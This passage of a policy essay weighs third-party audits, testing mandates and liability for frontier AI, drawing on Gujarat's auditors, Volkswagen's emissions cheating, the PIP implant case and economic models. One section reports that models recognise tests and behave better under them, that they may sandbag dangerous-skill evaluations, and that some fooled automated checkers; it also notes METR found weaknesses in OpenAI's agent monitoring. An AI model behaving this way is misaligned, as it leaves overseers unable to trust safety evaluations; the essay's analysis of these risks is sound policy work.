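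The market is also much smaller. In the experiment's first year, 42 auditing firms worked for the plants. AI has only about five frontier developers, and few people outside them can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. An assessor that reviewed every developer would also learn all their secrets.

Truthful reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish the violations they revealed. But SB 53 wouldn't let anyone order a developer to fix a model, even if an assigned assessor found that it gives dangerous medical advice.

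### A test the product could recognise

A good choice of tester doesn't help if the product can detect the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could detect the official emissions test, which followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. When the software found signs of the test, such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still, it ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

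Even a fully independent laboratory would have passed these cars if it had run only the official test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported the discrepancy after driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They weren't working for Volkswagen or looking for fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the cheating in September 2015 after American regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

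Customers could not notice this fault because the cars drove well and used little fuel. In a 2016 settlement, Volkswagen set aside up to $10 billion to buy back about 475,000 cars from American owners or compensate them.

### A certificate that promised less than it seemed to

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold nearly a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010. It filled many with industrial silicone to save money. PIP needed a certificate from an approved private body to sell the implants in Europe, and it got one from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises 13 times and never found a breach of the rules. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after the implants had ruptured unusually often. By then about 400,000 women had received them.

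PIP went into liquidation, so thousands of patients pursued the certifier instead. They won, lost and won again:

- **2013:** A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable and ordered it to pay damages.
- **2015:** An appeal court cleared the company. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women would have to pay back what they had received.
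- **2017:** The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by a German patient who wanted €40,000. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) explains that certifiers could rely on the manufacturer's data and didn't have to inspect the implants themselves.
- **2018:** France's highest civil court overturned the 2015 decision, and the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) took over the case.
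- **2021:** The Paris court ordered provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000 per patient. In a separate case, a court in Aix-en-Provence awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).
- **2023:** The highest court, the Cour de cassation (2023), confirmed that TÜV Rheinland was liable. It sent some of the claims to another appeal court, in Lyon.

The Cour de cassation agreed that a certifier doesn't normally have to make surprise visits, but held that it must investigate warning signs. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had access to accounts showing that PIP bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and none in 2004. The court also found that the auditors had played down faults and grown steadily closer to the manufacturer.

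TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that PIP systematically hid the industrial gel, and that French criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud. TÜV Rheinland also says its job was to check PIP's procedures, not the finished implants. That was largely true under the rules at the time, but a patient who saw the safety mark was unlikely to know this.

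An AI audit could mislead customers in the same way. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, it may truthfully report that the developer complied, even if the framework is weak. PIP's patients could at least sue the certifier, but the FRONTIER Act's broad immunity for licensed assessors would prevent most AI users from suing theirs.

### Why passing a test is weak evidence

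Suppose a tester holds 1,000 long conversations about health with a chatbot and it never gives dangerous advice. If the chatbot's true failure rate were 3 in 1,000, the tester would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The tester therefore can't confidently rule out a slightly lower rate. At that rate, if 5 million people each had one such conversation in a week, nearly 15,000 of them could get dangerous advice.

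Even this calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools it can use and what other software it works with. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat but helps with it as part of an agent that carries out many small steps. A deployer that builds such an agent can't assume that the developer's test results apply to the agent.

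Testers can also score the replies unreliably. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that red-teaming scores for different systems often aren't comparable, because the testers measured success differently. The paper also cites an experiment in which models gave deceptive replies that fooled every automated checker the researchers tried. A checker might, for instance, count instructions that sound dangerous but don't work as a successful attack, which would make the model look less safe than it is.

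An AI model can also behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did, without anyone programming it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. It also found that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct". A model may detect that a situation is artificial, such as when a fictional company has left its passwords in an obvious place, and might then behave better than it would with a real customer. In a test of dangerous skills, it might deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

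Assessors can make it harder to cheat on safety tests by copying the approach that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. They could test through ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer, and build test conversations from real ones that users have agreed to share. With enough access, they could also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test.

A test result can also go out of date, as GPT-4o's did when OpenAI changed its style and memory. This can happen without retraining if the developer changes the model's standing instructions, loosens a filter, connects a new tool or sends some users to a cheaper model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should name the version and settings it covers and lapse automatically when they change materially. They admit that nobody has agreed on how large a change counts as material.

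A developer usually learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a model encourages even one test user to stop taking medication, the developer knows it has a fault to fix. A passing score doesn't rule out that fault, because the model might still give the same advice to people who weren't in the test.

### How deep should an audit go?

Brundage and colleagues published their proposal for frontier AI auditing in January 2026. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a developer may have a well-tested flagship and a riskier version that it supplies to one customer. Their audits would cover false medical information and chatbots' role in self-harm as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

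| **Level** | **What the auditor does** | **What it can find** | **What it can miss** | **Rough cost** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Tests one system for weeks or a few months and mostly trusts the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| **2. Moderate** | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff and checking that customers get the model it tested | Careless work and selective reporting | Secret models and determined deception | $1 million or more |
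| **3. High** | Has full access for several years and monitors changes continuously | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| **4. Very high** | Also verifies the computer hardware and makes surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

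Customers would benefit most from the step from level 1 to level 2. A level 1 auditor might say that it found no sign of a danger in three weeks of testing, while a level 2 auditor could say that it repeated the developer's own tests and that the results apply to the product on sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced developers. In January they thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it.

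Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, so they might gain from more auditing. But they are unusually open about its limits, and their cost estimates suggest that developers could easily afford it. A level 2 audit at $1 million would cost a developer that counts as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act at most 0.01% of what it had spent on AI over three years.

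Testers with deep access can find weaknesses quickly. Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks with OpenAI's internal code and staff. Their review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by the AI testing group METR, described several weaknesses in how the company monitors its own AI agents. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR had not checked the fixes.

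### Is a licence enough?

The FRONTIER Act, California's SB 813 and Dean Ball's framework all rely on officially approved private assessors. Licensing can keep out unqualified firms and give the government a way to punish dishonest ones. Using private assessors also spreads power more widely than having one agency do all the testing.

But Gujarat already licensed its auditors when the false reports were common. The auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report. TÜV Rheinland had official approval too. Licensed assessors still have to compete for business if developers can choose among them.

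Brundage and colleagues also propose that lead auditors not own shares in the company they audit, and that people who move between developers and auditors wait before working on their former employer's case. A separate body would inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. In other professions, getting more than 10% or 15% of fees from one client raises concerns about an auditor's independence. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that limit.

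Brundage and colleagues would require money from a source other than the audited company at levels 3 and 4. They don't settle on a replacement for company payment, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Lawmakers could adapt the Gujarat system instead. A regulator might license eight assessors, pick one at random for each major release and pay it from a levy on developers. Twenty audits a year at $1 million each would cost five developers $4 million apiece. A developer could reject an assessor with a conflict of interest but couldn't choose the replacement. Random selection would also make it harder for politicians to send a hostile assessor to a company they dislike.

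CAISI could then repeat a sample of the assessors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. CAISI is a small agency, and this would take far fewer staff than testing every model itself. The assigned assessor would still need help from specialists in fields such as biology, and it might know less about a particular model than an assessor the developer had worked with for years. But the false reports in Gujarat suggest that letting developers choose assessors they know can do more harm than these drawbacks.

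### Secrecy and the customer's need to know

Developers have good reasons to keep some results and test questions secret. A detailed account of how a model helped testers make a toxin could also help a terrorist. If a developer publishes its test questions, it or its rivals may train models on them, and later scores will mean little. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that no major developer adequately discloses how far its test material overlaps with its training data, so customers can't tell whether a model has already been trained on the questions used to test it.

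One proposal, written for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, would base what developers may claim on what others can check. Developers would normally publish their test materials. If publication would be dangerous, they would show the materials to approved reviewers in confidence and publish a summary. If they couldn't do that either, they could still describe the test, but couldn't use it to claim that the model was safe enough to release.

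The same rule would work well for system cards. A customer needs to know whether an independent expert saw the evidence behind the words "low risk", but doesn't need the recipe for a toxin. Under the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, an auditor would also report what it had left out and why, including any access the developer refused. For example, a hospital could learn a lot from a report that the developer wouldn't let the auditor test the version hospitals use.

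Business customers could see more than the public version if they signed a confidentiality agreement, as some already do to see OpenAI's security audits. Consumers would still have to rely on the public version, because details shared with millions of people wouldn't stay secret.

Developers can publish most results about ordinary harms, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, without helping anyone build a weapon. If OpenAI had known in 2024 that GPT-4o stopped recommending doctors in long conversations, it could have published this without endangering anyone, and doing so might have persuaded Winters to listen to his relatives.

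## Is a testing requirement better than liability, or do they need each other?

In most economic models, testing requirements and liability need each other. Lawsuits give developers a reason to act on what their tests find, and required tests cover dangers that lawsuits can't deter because the victims wouldn't sue or the company couldn't pay. But economists mostly ask which rules prevent the most harm at the lowest cost, and a rule can do well by that measure without making developers answer to the people they have hurt.

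### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared safety rules with liability, meaning a company's duty to pay for harm it has caused. He argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether its victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

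Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. A company that has to pay for harm can use what it knows to decide which precautions are worth the money, so officials don't have to guess. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that under liability the keenest developers will be those that think their models are safest, whether or not they are right. Governments may also know things that developers don't, such as which weapons a terrorist group is trying to build.

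Whether an AI developer can pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the harm. OpenAI could easily pay Winters's medical bills, but no AI developer could compensate the victims of a major pandemic. A company can't lose more than its assets, however many people it hurts. Economists call this *limited liability*, and it means the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the harm exceeds those assets.

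Many victims will also never sue. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it. Someone who gets bad medical advice from an AI may blame the result on bad luck.

Courts are usually cheaper to run than inspections. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) points out that regulators check companies whether or not they harm anyone, while courts examine how careful a company was only after an accident. If one product in a hundred causes an accident, a court considers one case for every hundred products a regulator checks. Frontier AI is unusual because about five companies make products for hundreds of millions of people. Twenty audits a year might cover every major release, so the courts' cost advantage could disappear.

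For catastrophic risks, these factors favour regulation. For harm to customers, they are more evenly balanced. Developers know the most about the risks and can usually pay for the harm, which favours liability, but many injured customers won't sue, which favours regulation.

### Why a light rule can be enough

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows mathematically that combining regulation and liability is often best, because they fail for different reasons. A regulator that can't tell risky companies from safe ones has to set the same standard for all of them. Liability lets each company choose its own precautions, but a company spends too little on them if it might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay the damages.

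Suppose two developers each have a 1/(1 + *x*) chance of causing an accident after spending $*x* million on safety. The first developer's accident would do $4 million of harm, and the second's would do $196 million. Each should keep spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, which means the first should spend $1 million and the second $13 million.

The regulator knows only that the average harm is $100 million, so the best single standard is $9 million. That is far too much for the first developer and too little for the second. If there is no standard but victims sue in one case out of four, each developer acts as if the harm were a quarter of its real size. The first then spends nothing and the second spends $6 million.

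| | **Safer developer spends** | **Riskier developer spends** | **Total spending and expected harm** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal** | $1 million | $13 million | $30 million |
| **Same standard for both, no liability** | $9 million | $9 million | $38 million |
| **Liability alone, one victim in four sues** | Nothing | $6 million | $38 million |
| **$1 million minimum plus liability** | $1 million | $6 million | $37 million |

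In the last row, the regulator can lower the standard to a level that suits the safer developer, because the threat of lawsuits makes the riskier one spend more than the minimum anyway. The saving is small in this example, but it shows that a low safety standard isn't necessarily a bad one.

But this depends on how well lawsuits deter developers. If the riskier developer had only $25 million, it would voluntarily spend just $1.5 million. The regulator's best choice would then be to go back to requiring $9 million from both, and liability would add nothing. SB 53 is a light rule, and it covers catastrophes, the harms that lawsuits deter least.

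### A model of AI testing

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, applied similar economics to AI. They imagine a single developer that sells an AI product to *N* people. The product might harm everyone in society, for instance by making fraud easier or the financial system less stable. The developer suffers this harm along with its customers, so there are *N* + 1 victims. The model uses three quantities:

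- ***u*** is the total benefit if everyone uses the product. It is also the developer's revenue, because a company without competitors can charge people everything the product is worth to them.
- ***φ²*** is the harm to each person, which nobody knows in advance.
- ***σ²*** is the average of *φ²*, or the harm that people should expect before anyone has tested the product.

(In the full model, benefits and harms both grow with the square of the number of users. That factor is the same on both sides, so it drops out of the comparison.)

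The developer can release the product to everyone immediately or try it on a small group first. Either way, it learns the exact harm and can then decide whether to keep selling.

An unregulated developer compares its revenue with its own share of the harm, so it releases the product untested if *σ²* ≤ *u*. The total harm is *N* + 1 times the developer's share, so a test is worthwhile for society once *σ²* exceeds *u*/(*N* + 1). After the harm becomes known, the developer withdraws the product only if *φ²* exceeds *u*, although society would be better off without it once *φ²* exceeds *u*/(*N* + 1).

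Suppose *u* is 10 and *N* is 9. The product has a 10% chance of doing 40 units of harm to each person and otherwise does none, so *σ²* is 4. This is above society's threshold of 10/10 = 1, so a test is worthwhile. But it is below the developer's threshold of 10, so the developer releases the product without testing it.

Full liability would change its decision. It would expect to lose 4 from its own share of the harm and pay 36 in damages to the other nine people. Since 10 − 40 is negative, it would test first.

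Now suppose the developer can't pay more than its revenue. If the product turns out to be harmful, the other nine people suffer 360 units of harm between them, but the developer pays only 10. There is a 10% chance of this, so it expects to pay 1. Releasing the product untested is worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 to the developer, so it goes ahead.

A required test combined with capped liability stops the harmful release. In this example the test would be enough by itself, because a developer that knew it would suffer 40 units of harm wouldn't sell the product for 10. Liability matters for less extreme harms. Suppose a second product has a 30% chance of doing 5 units of harm to each person. A developer that found this harm in a test would still sell the product, because it would gain 10 and suffer 5, even though the total harm would be 50. If it also had to pay damages of up to 10, it would lose 5 by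 selling, so it wouldn't sell.

| **Rules** | **First product (10% chance of 40)** | **Second product (30% chance of 5)** |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Developer releases it untested and withdraws it if it proves harmful | Developer releases it untested and keeps selling it |
| **Required test only** | Developer stops before release if the test finds harm | Developer releases it even if the test finds harm |
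| **Capped liability only** | Developer releases it untested and withdraws it if it proves harmful | Developer releases it untested and withdraws it if it proves harmful |
| **Required test and capped liability** | Developer stops before release if the test finds harm | Developer stops before release if the test finds harm |
| **Full liability** | Developer tests by choice and stops if it finds harm | Developer tests by choice and stops if it finds harm |

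Developers resist testing in this model because it delays their sales. If testing the first product takes up a tenth of its useful life, the developer gains 0.6 by skipping the test and society loses 3. But a test isn't always worth the delay. If the chance of harm were 0.1% instead of 10%, *σ²* would be only 0.04, and requiring a test would only delay a useful product. Guerreiro and colleagues think the delay is a minor drawback because a test usually takes up a small part of a product's life. But a new frontier model comes out every few months, so testing could take up a larger part.

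### Why approval alone isn't enough

A government could also require developers to get its approval before release, without making them pay for harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that developers would still take too many risks, because they also choose how novel a product to build. In the model, more novel products are more useful but less predictable.

Suppose officials approve any product whose total benefit exceeds its total harm. A developer with nine customers can build a cautious product that is worth 9 to it and harms nobody, or a bolder one that is worth 10 to it but does 0.9 units of harm to each customer and to the developer itself. Both pass, because the bolder product's total harm is 9. The bolder product leaves society only 1 better off, while the cautious one leaves it 9 better off. But the developer bears only 0.9 of the harm, so it gains 9.1 from the bolder product and 9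 from the cautious one, and it builds the bolder one. If it had to compensate its customers, it would gain only 1 from the bolder product and would build the cautious one.

The FRONTIER Act's standard would have the same weakness, because a developer could meet it with a model much worse for the public than another it could have built.

Testing can justify building more ambitious products. In one of the paper's numerical examples, an unregulated developer chooses a novelty level of 0.6 and releases the product immediately. The best level for society would be 0.16 if the product couldn't be tested before release, but 10.7 if it could, because the developer could then stop a dangerous version before it reached the public.

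### Harm that users don't notice

Guerreiro and colleagues add an appendix on products that harm their own users, for instance by manipulating or misinforming them. The users ignore the harm when deciding whether to buy, and the developer doesn't suffer it. The appendix fits Winters's case better than the main model does.

In this version, an unregulated developer never tests for harm that users don't notice, and it never withdraws the product, whatever it learns later. If a chatbot is worth 10 to a user and does that user 40 units of unnoticed harm, the user will still pay 10 for it. Real customers do sometimes notice harm, as the complaints about OpenAI's flattering update showed. But the users whose protests brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 behaved more like the customers in the appendix.

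Capped liability is also less reliable here. If damages take all the developer's revenue, it earns nothing whether or not it sells the harmful product. It then has no financial reason to withdraw the product, although Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it will. If selling also gave it something that damages couldn't take away, such as data for training its next model, it would prefer to keep selling.

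Actual contracts can cap liability much lower than the model does, where injured people can claim everything the developer earns from the product. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, the company would keep nearly all of its revenue if only a few users were injured, unless a court refused to enforce the cap.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model has only one developer, so it does not count the customers a developer could lose to rivals while it tests. Competition would also push down prices, leaving developers less revenue to pay damages. Requiring every developer to test would prevent them from losing customers to rivals that skip testing, but it would not restore the revenue lost to lower prices.

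The model's test also reveals the exact harm. Suppose instead that a test of the first product catches a harmful version only half the time. After a pass, each person would still face a 5% chance of 40 units of harm, or about 2 units on average. That is twice society's threshold, but the developer would still release the product under capped liability. Releasing the product after a pass would be reasonable only if the test caught at least 77% of harmful versions.

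Someone also has to measure the harm and prove who caused it. A court can add up hospital bills, but it would struggle to put a value on a small increase in political polarisation. If only one victim in ten sued over the second product, the developer would expect to pay 4.5 in damages instead of 10. It would gain 10 − 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 by selling a product it knew was harmful. Testing and liability together can therefore fail if few people sue.

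The theory also doesn't depend on who gets the money. Guerreiro and colleagues describe the payments as taxes a regulator imposes on the developer, and their results would be the same if the government kept all the money. The rules could work as intended even if Winters got no compensation and no explanation of what had gone wrong.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A law that makes companies publish what they know about their products can discourage them from learning more. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this problem in a model where companies decide whether to pay for a test.

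Suppose a developer earns $12 million if customers know its chatbot is safe, $2 million if they know it is dangerous, and $6 million if they assume it is average. A test costs $2 million and is equally likely to find the chatbot safe or dangerous.

If the developer has to publish the result, it earns an average of $7 million with a test, before subtracting the test's cost. It earns $6 million without one, since customers know it isn't hiding anything. The test adds only $1 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't run it.

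If a developer can keep a bad result secret, customers are more suspicious of silence, and a developer that stays silent earns perhaps $5 million. If it tests, it earns $12 million after a good result and $5 million after a bad one, which it hides. The average is $8.5 million, $3.5 million more than it would earn without testing, so it runs the test.

Voluntary disclosure therefore leads to more testing, but customers never see the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Their model also explains why unraveling can stop partway even if customers are perfectly rational: when a developer discloses nothing, customers can't tell whether it got a bad result or never ran the test.

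Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to solve this problem by making companies run the right tests. American mattress makers, for example, had to test whether their mattresses resisted fire for 30 minutes, but not whether they resisted it for longer or gave off toxic smoke. AI regulators have a harder task, since a chatbot can go wrong in many more ways than a mattress.

In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the disclosure rule also makes no difference under strict liability, where a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Customers who know they will be fully compensated don't need to know about the risk. The rule can matter under negligence, because careful companies don't have to pay. The result for strict liability is hard to apply to chatbots, since money can't fully compensate someone for a dead child or permanent brain damage. Customers who know about a risk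 may also be able to protect themselves, for example by checking medical advice with a doctor.

A law could avoid much of this problem by naming the tests that developers must run and publish. If the law only required them to publish what they knew about bad medical advice, some might stop measuring it. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to developers, so they still have some room to avoid embarrassing ones.

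### The case for relying on courts

The law professor Gabriel Weil believes that liability should be the main way to hold AI developers accountable. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that regulation requires people to agree on the risks beforehand, and experts disagree widely about AI. Liability doesn't require this agreement, because a developer pays a lot if its model turns out to be dangerous and nothing if it turns out to be harmless. A developer that believes its model is safe should therefore have little to fear.

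Weil favours strict liability because courts in negligence cases tend to ask narrow questions. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts will likewise ask whether an AI developer followed standard safety practices, but not whether it should have built the model at all.

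Weil helped draft a Rhode Island bill that would hold developers liable for some harms even if they had been careful. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities. If neither the user nor any company that adapted the model could have foreseen this, the developer would have to pay. But the bill covers only injuries to people who aren't users, so it wouldn't help Winters. He considers liability especially important for third parties because they can't take their business elsewhere.

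In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that courts can find a company negligent for releasing a product that is too dangerous to sell, even if it took every known precaution. A developer that argued it couldn't control its model might only make the jury angrier. Ramakrishnan would also let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, so families wouldn't need an expert to show which test the developer should have run.

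Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because of what happens when a company can't pay for the harm. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe that does $200 billion of damage. It can choose between three safety programmes:

| **Programme** | **Cost** | **Chance of catastrophe** | **Developer's expected loss under strict liability** | **Expected damage to everyone** |
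|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| **Basic** | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| **Advanced** | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| **Comprehensive** | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme costs the developer least, at $60 million including its expected loss, but the comprehensive programme is best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant reason to do more than the basic programme, because a careful company might not have to pay damages.

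The numbers only partly support this. If the advanced programme were enough to satisfy a court, the developer would choose it, because spending $50 million would avoid costs of $60 million. But if only the comprehensive programme were enough, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid those costs, so it would choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Neither kind of liability would lead the developer to choose the programme society needs, but a law requiring that programme could.

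### The case for rules first

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, supported by *tort law*, under which injured people sue for compensation. They point out that lawsuits can take years, that most end in settlements, and that some harms, such as interference in an election, don't injure any one person enough to support a claim. But they also note that rules can fall behind the technology, and that a company may find it easier to influence one agency than many courts.

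Weil's objection about disagreement applies less to testing than to stricter rules. People who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still agree to measure what it can do, though they would need much more agreement to set a pass mark or ban a release. Weil also acknowledges that Congress could coordinate liability with safety testing and insurance requirements, so he doesn't see testing and liability as strict alternatives.

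Ramakrishnan has become more supportive of regulation. In September 2024 he argued in The Wall Street Journal that detailed safety rules might be premature and that tort law was a better way to regulate AI. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that independent experts or officials urgently needed the power to check developers' work. He especially worried that fear of lawsuits would discourage developers from investigating new dangers, since hardly anyone else knows enough to do it. Strict liability wouldn't remove that fear, because juries could still award punitive damages, as they did against Ford.

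Ramakrishnan suggests that lawmakers could also use liability law to encourage testing. A developer that lost a lawsuit would have to pay extra damages if it hadn't hired independent testers to look for the kind of danger involved, which would make avoiding tests more expensive. He doubts that this would be enough for the worst risks, since a bankrupt company can't pay extra damages either. It looks more promising for ordinary harms to customers, because developers can usually afford to pay for those.

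### The case for waiting

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that people are still working out what to expect of AI, and that judges without technical knowledge could steer its development in unintended ways. He adds that state officials may lack the expertise to enforce new laws, and that small developers can't afford to follow dozens of different ones. He also worries about "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their products safer. He wants Congress to set national rules.

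In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Daniel Lyons (2025) makes a related argument against special liability rules for AI. He thinks the general law can deal with harmful conduct, and that higher penalties for using AI would discourage people from adopting it and favour large companies over start-ups.

These are better arguments against a patchwork of detailed state laws than against testing or liability in general. Small developers could struggle to follow fifty different sets of testing rules, but laws such as SB 53 place their main duties on large companies. Weil also points out that the basic rules of negligence are much the same in every state, so lawsuits don't create as much of a patchwork as Frazier fears.

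People can be hurt by AI, and sue, before Congress acts. Frazier acknowledges that, without federal rules, cases such as Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI will probably shape the law by default. If judges lack technical expertise, they need better evidence, such as results from tests that the developer had to run before anyone was injured. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) examines how regulators can gather information before a company acts, and whether a company that complies should then be safe from lawsuits. For AI, much depends on how good that information is.
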